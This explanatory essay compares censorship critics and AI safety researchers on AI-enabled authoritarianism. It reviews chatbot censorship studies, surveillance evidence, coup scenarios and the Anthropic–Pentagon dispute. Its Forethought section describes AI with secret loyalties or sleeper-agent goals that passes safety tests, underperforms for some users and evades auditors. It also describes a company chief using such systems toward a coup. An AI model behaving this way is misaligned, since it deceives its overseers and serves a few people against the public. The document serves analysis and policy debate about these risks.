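# AI-enabled authoritarianism: a danger that censorship critics and AI safety researchers both name

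## The two camps and the critics' case against political control of AI

AI-enabled authoritarianism is rule by one person or a small group that uses artificial intelligence to monitor, persuade or coerce a population and to escape checks on its power. Some of it already exists. Chinese law, for instance, requires companies to keep their chatbots from producing content that the government considers subversive. Other parts, such as a coup by a handful of people using AI systems in place of soldiers, are still forecasts. Censorship critics and AI safety researchers often disagree with each other, but both warn about AI-enabled authoritarianism.

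A few terms are central to their quarrel. *Alignment*, in the narrow sense used here, means that an AI system tries to do what the people directing it want, whether or not their aims are decent. *Misalignment* means that a system pursues goals those people did not intend. In an *AI takeover*, misaligned systems gain control over humanity. *State misuse* means that a government uses AI to repress people or seize illegitimate power, and the AI works as directed. Suppose an interior ministry orders an AI system to list everyone who has asked a chatbot about a strike. If the system compiles the full list, it is aligned, and the ministry has committed state misuse. If it secretly leaves out names because of some goal it picked up in training, it is misaligned, even though the people left out might benefit.

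Censorship-focused critics are writers, investors and officials who think the main danger of AI is political control over its output and what it is used to monitor. Safety researchers study how advanced AI could cause catastrophe, either by its own actions or through its users. The two camps are not on warm terms. David Sacks, an investor, adviser to Donald Trump and one of the best-known critics, said in a September 2026 interview for CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe* that fear of AI harming people was "becoming a panic". But some people belong to both camps. Elon Musk has warned for years that AI could escape human control, and he also argues that the great danger is an AI that people have trained to lie. On the safety side, Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, and the research group Forethought have written about rulers with obedient AI as well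 as AI that disobeys.

### The argument from the "control layer"

Marc Andreessen co-created Mosaic, the first widely used web browser, and now runs the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z). He made the critics' case in a December 2024 interview with the journalist Bari Weiss, which The Free Press published as *Marc Andreessen on AI, Tech, Censorship, and Dining with Trump*. He said that social media took about a decade to become a "censorship machine", and that the AI companies learnt from this and built their own censorship machines from the start. UnHerd quotes him calling political control of AI "a thousand times more dangerous" than political control of social media, or maybe a million times.

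The multiplier is an informal figure from a podcast, but there is a reason behind it. A social network controls which posts people see. Andreessen expects AI to become "the control layer for everything in the future", meaning that patients, pupils and citizens will go through an AI system to deal with a hospital, a school or a government office. A slanted news feed can misinform people, but a slanted AI system in that role could also turn them away. Hot Air (2024) transcribed a longer version of his remarks, in which he compares the result to a Chinese-style social credit system and credits Musk with the point about training an AI to lie.

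He also said that officials in the Biden administration had told him not to back AI start-ups, because the government meant to let a few large companies develop AI under close control. This is one man's account of private meetings, and he invests in start-ups for a living, so it calls for some caution. The claim matters to the argument because a government can pressure a few companies much more easily than it can pressure hundreds.

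Sacks, whom Trump had just picked as White House adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, shared a clip of the interview with the comment "Make Orwell Fiction Again", according to the advocacy site MRC Free Speech America. Eleven months later he developed the thought on Andreessen's podcast, in a16z's *David Sacks* (2025). He said the right model for AI's danger is George Orwell's *1984*, not *The Terminator*, the film in which machines turn on humanity. DeSoto reports in *Trump Tech Czar Says AI's Danger More Like Orwell's '1984' Than 'Terminator'* that Sacks thought the phrase "woke AI" made the problem sound trivial. He had in mind AI that rewrites history in real time to suit whoever is in power. He put part of the blame on state laws against algorithmic discrimination, meaning automated decisions that disadvantage protected groups. Even someone who likes such laws can see the worry, because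 a developer who is liable for unequal outcomes has a reason to adjust a model's answers in ways users cannot easily see.

By June 2026 Sacks had left his White House post but still chaired the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, according to Asianet Newsable. Senator Bernie Sanders had just proposed that the public take a 50% stake in the largest American AI companies. Sacks replied on X that government ownership would speed up a fusion of companies and state that he saw happening already (quoted in Ma, 2026, *Former AI czar calls Sanders' proposal for government equity a 'stupidity tax'*). "AI won't just moderate posts; it will curate reality," he warned, and the government could use it for mass surveillance of Americans and to make benefits conditional on approved behaviour.

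This was more than a partisan reaction, since Trump spoke warmly of a federal "partnership" with the AI companies on the same day. The critics are also insiders; Andreessen sits on the same presidential council, according to CSIS's *Beyond P(doom)*. Neither man opposes the technology, but both worry about who gets to set its rules. In a 2026 conversation with Joe Rogan that a16z posted, Andreessen again discussed censorship and centralized power, but he mainly described AI as a universal layer of "cognitive augmentation" that gives one person the abilities of a team.

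The critics argue that because many people get their information through a few AI systems, whoever can dictate the answers can shape what those people believe. The same systems can record what each person asks, so they can be used for surveillance as well as persuasion. Once people also have to go through these systems to reach services they depend on, whoever controls the systems can reward and punish them.

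The claim about belief has decent support. *LLMs are ideological chameleons*, a study of chatbots and Brazilian politics, describes large language models (the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT) as de facto defaults in search engines. It also cites evidence that messages written by these models shift political attitudes about as much as human-written arguments. On that evidence, a ruler would gain mainly from reach rather than from greater persuasiveness, because one set of instructions could shape millions of conversations.

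Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models reflect the ideology of their creators*, had 19 popular models describe 3,991 politically prominent people, then judged how favourably each model portrayed each person. The portrayals differed between Chinese, Russian, Arabic and Western models, but they also differed among the American ones, particularly on progressive values. This fits Andreessen's view that a model reflects the politics of the people who build it. It also means that someone who can choose between even a few American chatbots has access to different political views. The critics' argument therefore requires something that makes the chatbots agree, and a law could do that.

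### What Chinese models refuse to answer

China has such a law. Rules from 2023 require generative AI to uphold "core socialist values" and forbid content that incites subversion or undermines national unity. Providers whose services could sway public opinion must pass a security assessment before releasing them, and the internet regulator afterwards audits how the models handle politically sensitive questions.

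Pan and Xu (2026), in *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, measured how often models refuse to answer questions about Chinese politics. They drew 145 questions from three sources: events that censors had removed from social media, Human Rights Watch reports, and Chinese-language Wikipedia pages that the government had individually blocked. They put the questions to nine models, in 100 separate conversations per model, and shuffled the order each time. Four of the models were Chinese (BaiChuan, ChatGLM and Ernie Bot from 2023, DeepSeek from 2025), and five were American, from the Llama 2 and GPT families. Asked in Chinese, BaiChuan refused 60% of the time, DeepSeek about 36%, Ernie Bot 32% and ChatGLM 10%. No American model refused more than 2.8% of the time.

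Users can at least see a refusal, but they may not notice a false answer. DeepSeek's answers were also completely inaccurate about 22% of the time, compared with 6% to 10% for the American models and about 8% for the Chinese models BaiChuan and ChatGLM. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned Nobel Peace laureate, as a Japanese scientist known for contributions to nuclear weapons technology. Readers who already know about Liu will recognize the error, but Pan and Xu expect the harm to fall on those asking for the first time, who have no reason to suspect it.

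The Chinese models' refusals could come from the law, or only from Chinese training data, from which decades of censorship had already removed material. If the data alone were responsible, the models should have answered freely when Pan and Xu switched to English. They did refuse less in English, but the difference between languages was much smaller than the difference between Chinese and American models. The two groups behaved far more alike on 30 less sensitive topics. ChatGLM, which refused least among the Chinese models, was also the only one whose tested version predated the 2023 rules. This evidence suggests that the law plays a part, but Pan and Xu are clear that it does not establish cause. ChatGLM's academic origins, for example, could also explain why it refused less.

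Most of those models are now old. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, tested newer ones with a design that better addresses the objection that some models are just cautious. They wrote requests for help with lawful, peaceful political activity and set a version of each in China, a foreign democracy and an invented place. Only the two city names and the word for the government changed between versions. The table gives the share of English-language requests that the models refused.

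| Models | Set in China | Set in a foreign democracy | Set in an invented place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese (Doubao, DeepSeek, Qwen3.8 Max, Kimi K2.6) | 86.1% | 24.0% | 28.5% |
| American (GPT-4o, GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.5 Flash) | 22.9% | 0.0% | 0.3% |

Kimi, for example, drew up a practical plan for a petition in a Canadian city. When the researchers substituted Chinese cities, it declined and pointed the user to official channels.

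The 86% figure comes from requests in English. In Chinese, the extra refusal rate for requests about China was 42 percentage points smaller. Heavily qualified or evasive replies were more common in Chinese, at 23% of answers against 2% in English, but counting them as refusals does not close the gap between the languages. In both languages, the models treated the same request differently when it concerned the developer's own government, which is the finding that matters for the critics.

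The evidence for surveillance is thinner. Any chatbot provider can keep a log. In manual tests, Pan and Xu found that censorship can apply to a whole account as well as a single answer, with possible suspension after repeated blocked questions. A provider can only do that if it tracks who asks what. Neither team looked at whether such records reach the police. Andreessen himself said in 2024 that AI that grants or withholds services was "not in charge yet".

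### Legal compulsion and company choice

The American row of the table suggests that not every refusal is state censorship. No American law requires a developer to refuse help with a petition in Beijing, yet the American models turned down nearly a quarter of the requests set in China and almost none of the others. Liu and colleagues do not establish why. Companies also alter answers for their own reasons. In *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About* (2025), a count of refusals to questions about political figures, the app version of Google's Gemini refused more across the board because of its safety filters, while Chinese companies' models refused more questions about Chinese figures than about figures from elsewhere.

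The critics' favourite example also comes from Gemini. In early 2024 its image generator produced a black George Washington and other racially anachronistic pictures of historical figures, and Google took the feature down. Andreessen calls the result "100% intentional". He is probably right about the policy, since people inside AI companies do write down what a model should and should not produce and then build those rules in. It is more doubtful that anyone at Google wanted those particular pictures, since the company withdrew the feature instead of defending it.

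No law had required those pictures. People ridiculed them in public, rivals were free to offer something else, and Google backed down. In China, by contrast, a developer that wants its chatbot to speak candidly about Liu Xiaobo cannot lawfully release it, and a user who is tired of refusals will find that the same rules apply to other chatbots. China is therefore much better evidence for the critics' fear. The Gemini episode supports the weaker claim that a few employees in a free country can skew what a very large number of people see, at least until somebody notices.

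The critics have a good point, however, that compulsion and choice can be hard to tell apart. A government that works closely with two or three AI companies, or owns half of each, might never need to pass a censorship law, because it could simply ask the companies to censor.

A ruler who dictates what every chatbot says still needs people to collect taxes, arrest protesters and keep the power stations running, and those people can refuse to work even if they are badly informed. Liu and colleagues' experiment offers some evidence of how much this matters. The Chinese models refused 33% of requests that only voiced a political opinion, but 60% of requests to organize other people and 54% of requests to organize people in *support* of the government. Earlier research on Chinese censorship likewise found that censors tolerate a fair amount of criticism and suppress most heavily whatever helps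 people act together. Criticism even helps rulers learn which policies are failing. Liu and colleagues accordingly treat censorship as one instrument of control alongside monitoring, propaganda and some responsiveness to grievances.

Governments fear collective action because they depend on the people who might take part. Andreessen and Sacks explain how AI could keep those people from finding out that others share their discontent. They say much less about what would keep a regime in power if its soldiers and officials stopped obeying anyway, or about what would change if the regime no longer needed them.

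## How AI could free rulers from depending on people

Safety researchers start with the soldiers and officials rulers depend on, who watch each other in a crisis before deciding whether to obey. In the podcast interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups* (AXRP, 2025), Davidson, of Forethought, draws on Naunihal Singh's book *Seizing Power* to explain that soldiers don't want to fight their own side, so they tend to back whoever they expect to win. Plotters therefore capture a radio station and announce that the generals have joined them. If nobody contradicts the broadcast, more units fall into line and the announcement becomes true. Davidson thinks a tenth of an army can be enough for a coup, as long as the rest don't find out how many of them object.

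Once in power, a new regime needs the rest of society to keep working. Davidson mentions a military government in Ghana that became so unpopular that it handed power back to a more democratic one. Elected leaders who remove the checks on their power one at a time (scholars call this an executive coup) also need a coalition of supporters, and must give those supporters reasons they can defend in public. Sufficiently capable AI could do all these people's work without the ruler having to persuade it.

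In his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei makes the same point about existing dictatorships. They can only be as cruel as the people carrying out their orders will tolerate, and he expects AI to remove that limit. He means systems that are smarter than a Nobel laureate in most fields, can work alone for weeks, and can run as millions of copies. He thought they might be one or two years away, or possibly much further.

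### Amodei's four tools

Fully autonomous weapons are the tool that would replace people most directly. Amodei imagines millions or billions of armed drones, each with its own AI and all coordinated by a stronger one, that could defeat any army and follow every citizen. A commander has to allow for the fact that a soldier may refuse to shoot at a crowd from his own town. With a drone army, a handful of people could give the order without anyone else's agreement. The war in Ukraine already relies heavily on drones, though Amodei notes that they are not yet fully autonomous.

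A secret police force has to choose whom to watch, because reading letters and listening to calls takes people. AI surveillance would remove that limit. Amodei expects powerful AI to break into almost any computer system, make sense of all the messages it finds, and list everyone who disagrees with the government, including people who have never said so outright. He says the US government could probably record every conversation on public streets without violating the Constitution. Nobody could have sorted through that many recordings before, but AI could transcribe and link them to work out the loyalties of most citizens. It could also spot discontented soldiers before they discover how many others agree with them.

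Propaganda aims to weaken the population's willingness to resist. Amodei describes a personal AI agent that gets to know someone over years and gradually shapes all their opinions, which he thinks could amount to brainwashing many people, perhaps most. This is the least well supported of his four forecasts. He extrapolates from users who have developed delusions or romantic attachments while talking to chatbots. Those cases suggest that some people are very susceptible, but a government would need to influence most people, and in a direction it chose. The persuasion studies described earlier found AI-written messages about as effective as human ones, an effect much weaker than brainwashing.

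The last tool is strategic advice from what Amodei calls a "virtual Bismarck". What limits a ruler's power here is his need for able ministers and generals, who are also the people best placed to overthrow him. Political scientists call this the loyalty-competence trade-off. Seva Gunitsky explains in *Dictators Want to Automate Their Henchmen. Good Luck!* (2026) that dictators usually settle for loyal mediocrities and then govern badly. An AI adviser might give them competent advice without creating a potential rival.

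One objection Amodei considers is that nuclear weapons would still deter a country from conquering others with drones. He is not confident they would, because powerful AI might find ways to locate nuclear submarines, manipulate the people who operate the weapons, or attack the satellites that detect launches. A country might also fall to surveillance and propaganda alone, with no clear moment for a nuclear response. These are guesses about future capabilities, and he accepts that deterrence might hold. Even if it does, nuclear weapons would do little to protect people from their own government's drones.

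The other objection is that defenders can build drones too, secure their computers and teach people to resist propaganda. Amodei replies that these defences only work with AI about as powerful as the attacker's, so they depend on nobody getting too far ahead. He worries that a lead could grow by itself, since each generation of AI can help design the next.

Amodei does not think people would be safe even if no country gets ahead. Several powers could each have AI strong enough to hold off the others, and use it at home against citizens who have nothing comparable. He compares this to the rival empires in *Nineteen Eighty-Four*, the novel that Sacks also prefers to *The Terminator* as a warning about AI. This is a good reason to doubt that competition between states is enough protection, because a balance of power between governments does not give their citizens any power.

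### Loyal AI and exclusive access

Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, describes how a small group or one person could get hold of such tools and use them to seize a state. It identifies three things that would make this easier.

*Singular loyalty* means that an AI workforce openly obeys one leader above the law or the institution. In the paper's military example, a country facing a dangerous rival buys robots to replace soldiers. The head of state, as commander-in-chief, insists that the robots obey him. The developers train them to follow both the law and the head of state, but in the rush nobody decides which takes priority when the two conflict. The robots will then obey some illegal orders. This is easier to believe than a conspiracy because nobody has to be planning a coup when the army buys the robots. Davidson adds in the interview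 that current American law might allow robots that simply obey the commander-in-chief.

An AI system has a *secret loyalty* if it appears to serve everyone while covertly serving one person or group. Researchers have already built experimental "sleeper agents", models that hide their real goal until they can act on it. A company can derive its whole AI workforce from a few systems, so compromising those few could be enough.

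*Exclusive access* means that only a few people can use the most capable AI systems. These people could develop weapons without human engineers who might alert the authorities, or hack robots that the army already uses. They could also get much better political advice than their opponents.

The report describes one path to a coup that starts inside an AI company, where the chief executive replaces the staff with AI systems that follow instructions. This could look quite ordinary at the time. In one example, a company trains an AI to replace its senior engineers and to follow any legal instruction. Some engineers ask for ethical limits as well, but managers persuade the company that these would hurt productivity.

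The chief executive then tells these systems to make the next generation secretly loyal to him, and no employees are left to object. That generation designs its successors with the same hidden loyalty and works hard to pass safety tests. If the company is far enough ahead of its rivals, it becomes the main supplier of AI for building military systems and the only organisation with the expertise to check them. The army tests the robots, finds nothing and deploys them. The chief executive can then order a coup whenever he likes. Davidson thinks 10% of the robots could be enough to carry it out if the rest are built to do nothing during a constitutional crisis.

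Each of the three risk factors makes the others worse. Staff who have been replaced by obedient systems cannot report a hidden loyalty, so singular loyalty inside a company helps its leader create secret loyalty. Exclusive access to superhuman AI makes both kinds of loyalty easier to establish. A president could ask the AI how to get obedient robots past the legislature, and a chief executive could use it to hide loyalties too well for outside auditors to find. Secretly loyal AI can also produce exclusive access by doing its best work for one person and deliberately underperforming for everyone else, and it could even give that person's opponents bad advice.

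The authors estimate that by 2030 an AI company could run the equivalent of 5 to 50 billion human workers. They assume the company can afford 1 to 10 billion copies of a system that matches a person, and that every copy works all 8,760 hours in a year. An average American works about 1,800 hours, so each copy counts as roughly five people.

The number of copies is very uncertain. The calculation assumes that AI will get as much work out of each computing operation as the human brain does, and the report's figures for the brain run from 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ operations per second. Its numbers imply a company with about 10²³ operations per second in total, enough for ten billion copies at the low figure for the brain but only a million at the high one. A footnote therefore gives a range of 5 million to 50 billion workers, so the larger estimate is at the optimistic end. Even 5 million workers who answer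 to one person would outnumber any country's standing army.

The report openly assumes AI far beyond what existed when it came out in April 2025: systems that beat top human experts at weapons design, strategy and hacking, and robots that can fully replace soldiers and manual labourers. It cites a rough estimate that a humanoid robot costs $18 an hour to run and that mass production could bring this below $1, but the robots would also have to become much more capable. It also notes that many researchers and industry leaders think AI could plausibly surpass human experts within five or ten years. A coup by robot soldiers depends on the robots as well as the AI, but an elected leader who uses AI in government offices to watch and target opponents could get much of the way to seizing power without robots.

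### How well AI serves autocrats today

AI has helped today's autocrats most with surveillance. PRIO's *AI is neither the autocrat's silver bullet nor democracy's death sentence* describes how facial recognition and movement tracking have made it much harder for dissidents to organise anonymously. In Xinjiang, the Chinese authorities combine biometric data, phone tracking and AI risk scores to monitor the Uyghur population.

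Digital repression is spreading. In *The Disruptive Politics of AI*, a report for the Carnegie Endowment, Feldstein and Joshi (2026) give an average digital repression score across countries of 0.12 in 2021 and 0.16 in 2025. The number of countries above the average rose from 86 to 91. They think AI is a big part of the reason, because it lets security forces search messages, bank records and drone footage far faster than people could. Falling prices have also let poorer states afford it. Their explanation is plausible, but the scores do not show that it is right, because the rise also reflects internet shutdowns, which do not require AI.

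They also point to rulers who fell despite digital repression. In Hungary, exposure of corruption and new media channels outside state control helped voters remove a powerful incumbent, and in Nepal and Bangladesh, young protesters with smartphones forced out their leaders. These cases show that people can defeat digital repression at its current level. They are weaker evidence about the kind of state Forethought describes, because all three governments still depended on human police and officials.

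People also still make the important decisions in most known misuse of AI. *On Anthropic's AI Misuse Report*, by the security expert Bruce Schneier (2026), quotes highlights from Anthropic's account of how people misused its model Claude. The repression cases included automated dossiers, analysis of biometric data and communications, and the targeting of people abroad. AI agents did more and more of the work, but humans chose the targets, set the goals and reviewed important results. Influence operations used fake news sites and invented journalists to publish a great deal but often got little genuine engagement, which is another reason to be sceptical about brainwashing.

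Anastasopoulos and Lian (2026), in *The Limits of Authoritarian AI*, argue that predicting dissent involves a built-in trade-off, because any system that scores people for risk needs a cut-off. Suppose 1,000 people in a country of ten million would organise against the government, and the system catches 95% of them while wrongly flagging 1% of everyone else. It will flag about 101,000 people, of whom only 950 are organisers. If the regime arrests everyone on the list, it will turn many families against it. It could raise the cut-off to arrest fewer innocent people, but it would then miss more of the organisers.

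Anastasopoulos and Lian call this "the autocrat's calibration dilemma", and they think it makes China swing between crackdowns and sudden retreats. Their main example is the zero-covid policy. Local officials, whom Beijing judges on keeping order, enforced lockdowns rigidly for nearly three years. Protests broke out across the country in November 2022, with people holding up blank sheets of paper, and Beijing relaxed the rules on 7 December.

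Beijing's retreat from its lockdowns shows that a regime can back down, but it is not a very good test of AI. Lockdowns confined people whether or not any system had flagged them as disloyal, and economic pressure was also pushing Beijing to lift them. Better AI could also make a regime less likely to flag loyal people or miss disloyal ones, though it would never eliminate either error. More importantly, false arrests endanger a ruler only if the people they anger can hurt him, and Amodei and Forethought worry about a ruler whom those people can no longer hurt.

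China's rulers still have to care, at least about their own officials. Gunitsky describes a Chinese system called Zero Trust, which looked for corrupt officials by comparing records from over 150 state databases. It linked 8,700 people to embezzlement or nepotism. The officials under watch put pressure on local governments, which started to withdraw the system in 2019, seemingly because it worked too well.

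Nagawa (2026) argues in *Will AI Surveillance End Bureaucratic Autonomy?* that officials can resist abuses of power partly because politicians cannot see everything they think and do, and that AI is removing this limit by merging records once kept in separate systems. A leader who can identify and punish disloyal officials in large numbers does not have to replace them all with machines. However, somebody still has to carry out the punishment, and Lian points out in *Authoritarian AI's Last-Mile Problem* (2026) that a regime's enforcers can shirk, defect or disobey however much it sees.

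### The engineers who remain

Some governments would like to replace officials with AI. The head of the Russian broadcaster RT has said some of its presenters do not exist, and that she likes this because the police will never search their homes. A Russian minister has suggested that AI could replace half of the country's officials. The United Arab Emirates has announced that AI agents will take over half of its federal government operations within two years.

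Gunitsky and Schneier argue in an essay for *Foreign Affairs* that such plans would shift a ruler's dependence to engineers, not end it. Engineers have to build, maintain and retrain the systems, and their work is too technical for the ruler to judge. The essay calls them "digital praetorians", after the Roman guard that protected emperors and ended up auctioning the empire. They decide which threats the software flags and how it presents them to the ruler. During the Wagner mercenaries' march on Moscow in 2023, Putin relied on his security services to tell him what was happening. A future ruler might rely on software instead, and engineers who had made a deal with the rebels could delay its alerts by a few hours.

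The sabotage is hypothetical, but there is evidence that engineers have bargaining power. When IT specialists began leaving Russia in 2022, the Kremlin gave tech workers deferments from conscription, subsidised their mortgages and exempted their firms from taxes. Gunitsky points out that a regime cannot know in advance which few engineers it will need, so it has to keep all of them happy.

Most autocracies cannot build the best AI and will have to rent it from abroad. OpenAI and Oracle, for example, will operate the Emirates' giant new data centre. In June 2026 an American export order barred foreign nationals from Anthropic's two most advanced models, and the company had to switch them off for every customer until the government lifted the controls on 30 June. A dictator whose police force relied on those models would have lost them too. But cutting off access is not a complete remedy, because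 in some of the repression cases that Schneier quotes, the systems kept running locally after users lost access to the model.

The main weakness of the objection is that AI may learn to do the engineers' jobs, so a ruler might not depend on them for long. Gunitsky does not expect AI systems to run themselves in the foreseeable future, though he mentions a prominent researcher who told him they soon would. Forethought's company scenario begins with AI replacing the engineers. Amodei wrote that AI already did much of Anthropic's coding and might be only one or two years from building its own successors.

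Part of the objection would hold even then. A ruler who cannot check a human engineer's work cannot check an AI engineer's either. He might use a second system to inspect the first, but he would have to trust its supplier. The people who build the first automated engineers will also have a chance to give them a secret loyalty, and those people, or their boss, are the digital praetorians. Gunitsky and Schneier describe much the same danger as Forethought, but from the point of view of the ruler who might be overthrown.

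The number of people a ruler needs matters more to the public than whether he can do without people entirely. Soldiers in a conscript army have relatives among the protesters, and there are too many soldiers to bribe individually. A few hundred engineers running a government's AI systems may have no particular sympathy with the public, and the government can afford to make them all rich. If they do turn on the ruler, they may hand the same systems to someone else.

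## Whom to fear and what to do: where the agreement ends

Both camps want to prevent a government or a small clique from using AI to rule without anyone's consent. They disagree about who is likely to try. Amodei puts the Chinese Communist Party first. China is second only to the United States in AI and has the best chance of overtaking it, and its autocratic government already runs a high-tech surveillance state. He thinks AI-enabled totalitarianism may be the default outcome in China and in the autocracies that import its surveillance technology, and that the Chinese people are the most likely victims.

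Democracies that are competitive in AI come second on his list. They normally have safeguards that stop soldiers and spies from turning on their own citizens, but AI tools need so few operators that a government might use them to get around those safeguards, some of which he notes are already eroding. Undemocratic countries with large datacentres come third. Their governments could seize the datacentres and run advanced AI, although they could not develop better AI that way. AI companies come last. They have the expertise, the computing power and daily contact with millions of users, whom they could try to brainwash. But they lack the legitimacy and infrastructure of a state, and much of what they would need to do is illegal or would look very suspicious.

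Sacks worries most about the American government. When he talks about rewritten history, mass surveillance and benefits that depend on approved behaviour, he means Washington and the state legislatures. The critics also worry about China. In his 2023 essay *Why AI Will Save the World*, Andreessen called Chinese dominance of AI the greatest risk of all. Amodei wants the American government to have very powerful AI, within limits, but the critics doubt that a government will respect limits on a tool this useful.

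### A 23% chance

In *Paths to extreme power concentration*, a post for Forethought's newsletter, Stefan Torges (2026) gives a probability for each route to power. He estimates a 23% chance that fewer than 25 people end up controlling humanity's future, assuming that superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) arrives this century and that people have solved alignment by then.

Most of the risk involves a head of government. The two largest routes are an autocracy that overtakes the democracies in AI, which he puts at 2–10%, and a democratic leader who teams up with a leading AI company. Routes involving company leaders add up to only about 8%, mainly because a government can notice when a domestic company is growing dangerously strong and step in.

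These numbers are largely judgement. Torges set a range for each route using his gut estimates and a simple model, whose inputs were also gut estimates, and then added up the midpoints. He assumed a roughly 70% chance that one country could gain enough of an edge to dominate the others. Halving that chance would cut the total by nearly half.

The total also leaves out a dictator who uses AI to crush only one country, because Torges counts only groups that can choose the long-run direction of civilisation. So 23% is not an estimate of how likely AI-enabled authoritarianism is. His ranking is more useful than his total. Like Amodei, he worries more about governments than about companies, and the alliance he describes between a democratic leader and an AI company closely resembles the fusion of companies and state that Sacks warns about.

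### Arming democracies and limiting them

Amodei's first remedy is to stop selling chips, chip-making tools and datacentres to China. Chips are the biggest bottleneck on powerful AI. He thinks China is several years behind in making the best ones in quantity, and powerful AI may arrive in those years. People who favour sales say America wins if the world runs on American technology. Sacks made a version of this argument while in the White House, saying that if Nvidia could not sell to China, Huawei would take the market and use the income to catch up. Amodei compares such sales to arming North Korea with nuclear weapons and boasting that an American firm made the casings.

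Amodei has the better argument if he is right about the timing. But if powerful AI is 15 years away, China has time to build its own chip industry, and export controls give it a strong reason to. The controls also do nothing to restrain the American government and, if anything, give it more power over AI companies. The order that led Anthropic to switch off its two best models in June 2026 was also an export control, though on models rather than chips.

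He also wants AI companies to supply the armies and intelligence services of democracies, as Anthropic does. One objection is that this adds to the danger he describes, since democracies are second on his own list and a drone army built to defend Taiwan could also patrol an American city. Amodei acknowledges this tension and compares democracies to an immune system, which the body needs but which can also attack it. He sees no way to stop armed autocracies except to match and outclass them. He thinks democracies should use AI for defence in every way except those that would make them more like their autocratic enemies.

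He would ban domestic mass surveillance and mass propaganda. Autonomous weapons and AI strategists have legitimate uses in defence, so he asks for great caution with them, and perhaps oversight by branches of government other than the executive. He fears having too few "fingers on the button". He would then build an international taboo on the worst abuses and treat some of them as crimes against humanity. The weakness of this plan is that it depends on a government accepting these limits and continuing to accept them once it has the weapons.

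The camps are closest on domestic surveillance. Amodei wants new civil liberties laws, and possibly a constitutional amendment, because he doubts that existing law rules out mass recording in public. Sacks wants to keep the government from owning a stake in the companies that hold people's conversations. Someone could support both proposals. Keeping the government from owning shares in an AI company would not stop it from buying the company's services or demanding its records.

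### Whether safety rules build the machinery of censorship

Government oversight of AI companies divides the camps much more. Forethought wants governments to make developers disclose what their models can do, what rules they train the models to follow and how they use their computing power. It also wants developers to audit their models for secret loyalties, because there may be no human staff left to report such loyalties. Amodei agrees that companies need watching, because ordinary corporate governance exists to protect shareholders and prevent fraud, not to stop a seizure of power. He suggests that companies make public promises, such as not to stockpile military hardware.

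The critics argue that an office with the power to make a company change its model for safety can also make it change the model for politics. China's chatbot rules, which pair security assessments with political audits, support this argument. In his 2023 essay, Andreessen predicted that once a framework exists for restricting even the worst content, agencies and pressure groups will keep demanding more. Compliance also costs money, which large companies can afford more easily than start-ups, so strict rules may leave fewer companies for a government to pressure. For this reason, Sacks wanted a single federal standard to override the states' AI laws.

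A defender of oversight can reply that the risk of oversight depends on what inspectors are allowed to demand. An inspector can check whether a model secretly serves the head of the company that built it without approving what the model tells voters about immigration. Amodei also wants rules to be as simple as possible, because regulation often backfires. Forethought would build technical expertise in the legislature as well as the executive, so that a president's appointees are not the only people who understand the systems.

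This is a good reply, but it does not fully answer the critics. Forethought also recommends that companies train models to refuse to help with coups, and that governments require this. Such a rule seems reasonable, but a government could abuse it by calling a protest movement a coup. A narrow law backed by independent courts would make this abuse harder, but a would-be autocrat tries to remove both of those safeguards.

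On the other hand, a government can influence what models produce without a safety law. In July 2025, while Sacks was his AI adviser, Trump ordered federal agencies to buy only language models that meet official standards of truth-seeking and "ideological neutrality". The order covers government purchases, not what the public may use, so it is far milder than the Chinese rules. But officials must still decide what counts as neutral, and a company that wants federal contracts has a reason to take their views into account.

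### Competition and a single national project

The critics would rather rely on competition, and especially on open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Once a model is on people's own computers, a government can't quietly change its answers or take it away. Andreessen's essay argues that open-weight models should face no regulatory barriers.

Forethought also wants to spread access, because exclusive access is one of its three risk factors for a coup. It recommends that companies share their best systems with several independent groups, and that armies buy AI from more than one supplier. But it also wants companies to prevent unauthorised access to models that lack guardrails, and open release can undermine this because people can often strip the guardrails from an open-weight model. Open release also helps dictators, who can keep using a copy after its developer has turned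 against them. Sharing only with selected groups avoids these problems, but the critics will want to know who selects the groups.

The camps nearly agree about a single national AI project. Forethought advises governments to avoid centralising AI development unless that is necessary to reduce other risks, and to make any such project coup-proof. A single project might be easier to guard against foreign spies, for example, but the people in charge would have exclusive access to its AI from the start. Sacks opposed Sanders's plan for public ownership for a similar reason. The camps still disagree about Forethought's exception. Governments tend to cite other risks when they ask for emergency powers, and a critic would expect them to justify centralisation the same way.

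### Anthropic against the Pentagon

In early 2026 Anthropic and the American government fought over nearly the same limits that Amodei had proposed. The company had a $200 million contract with the Pentagon, according to Fortune (2026). Astral Codex Ten's *The Pentagon Threatens Anthropic* explains that the contract originally required the military to follow Anthropic's usage policy, as any other customer must.

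In January Pete Hegseth, the US defence secretary, told his department to put "any lawful use" language into its AI contracts. Anthropic loosened its terms for national security work but kept two prohibitions, on "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans". These details come from the court opinion that Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) summarises.

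Anthropic said it wanted the limits because AI could not yet do such work reliably and responsibly. According to *A Guide to the Pentagon's Dance With Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026), the Pentagon answered that private companies should not try to control how the military operates. The Pentagon has a point, since voters elect the government but not Anthropic's managers, and Amodei himself says that AI companies could abuse their power. But a promise to stay within the law does not rule out abuses that the law allows, and one of Amodei's main worries is that mass surveillance of public life may be legal.

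Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February and gave him three days to accept. Anthropic refused. Trump then told every federal agency to stop using its technology, and on 3 March Hegseth formally declared that Claude posed a "significant supply chain risk" to the department's systems. The department gave itself at most 180 days to remove Claude. Hegseth also announced that no military contractor could do business with Anthropic, which threatened far more of the company's income than losing the contract did.

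Anthropic challenged two versions of the designation, made under different laws, and the courts disagreed. In March a federal judge in California blocked the government's measures with a preliminary injunction. In August the court found that the designation was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). On 25 September an appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, upheld the other designation 2–1. The majority found "ample support" for the Pentagon's view that Claude was a security risk, and accepted that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was part of that risk.

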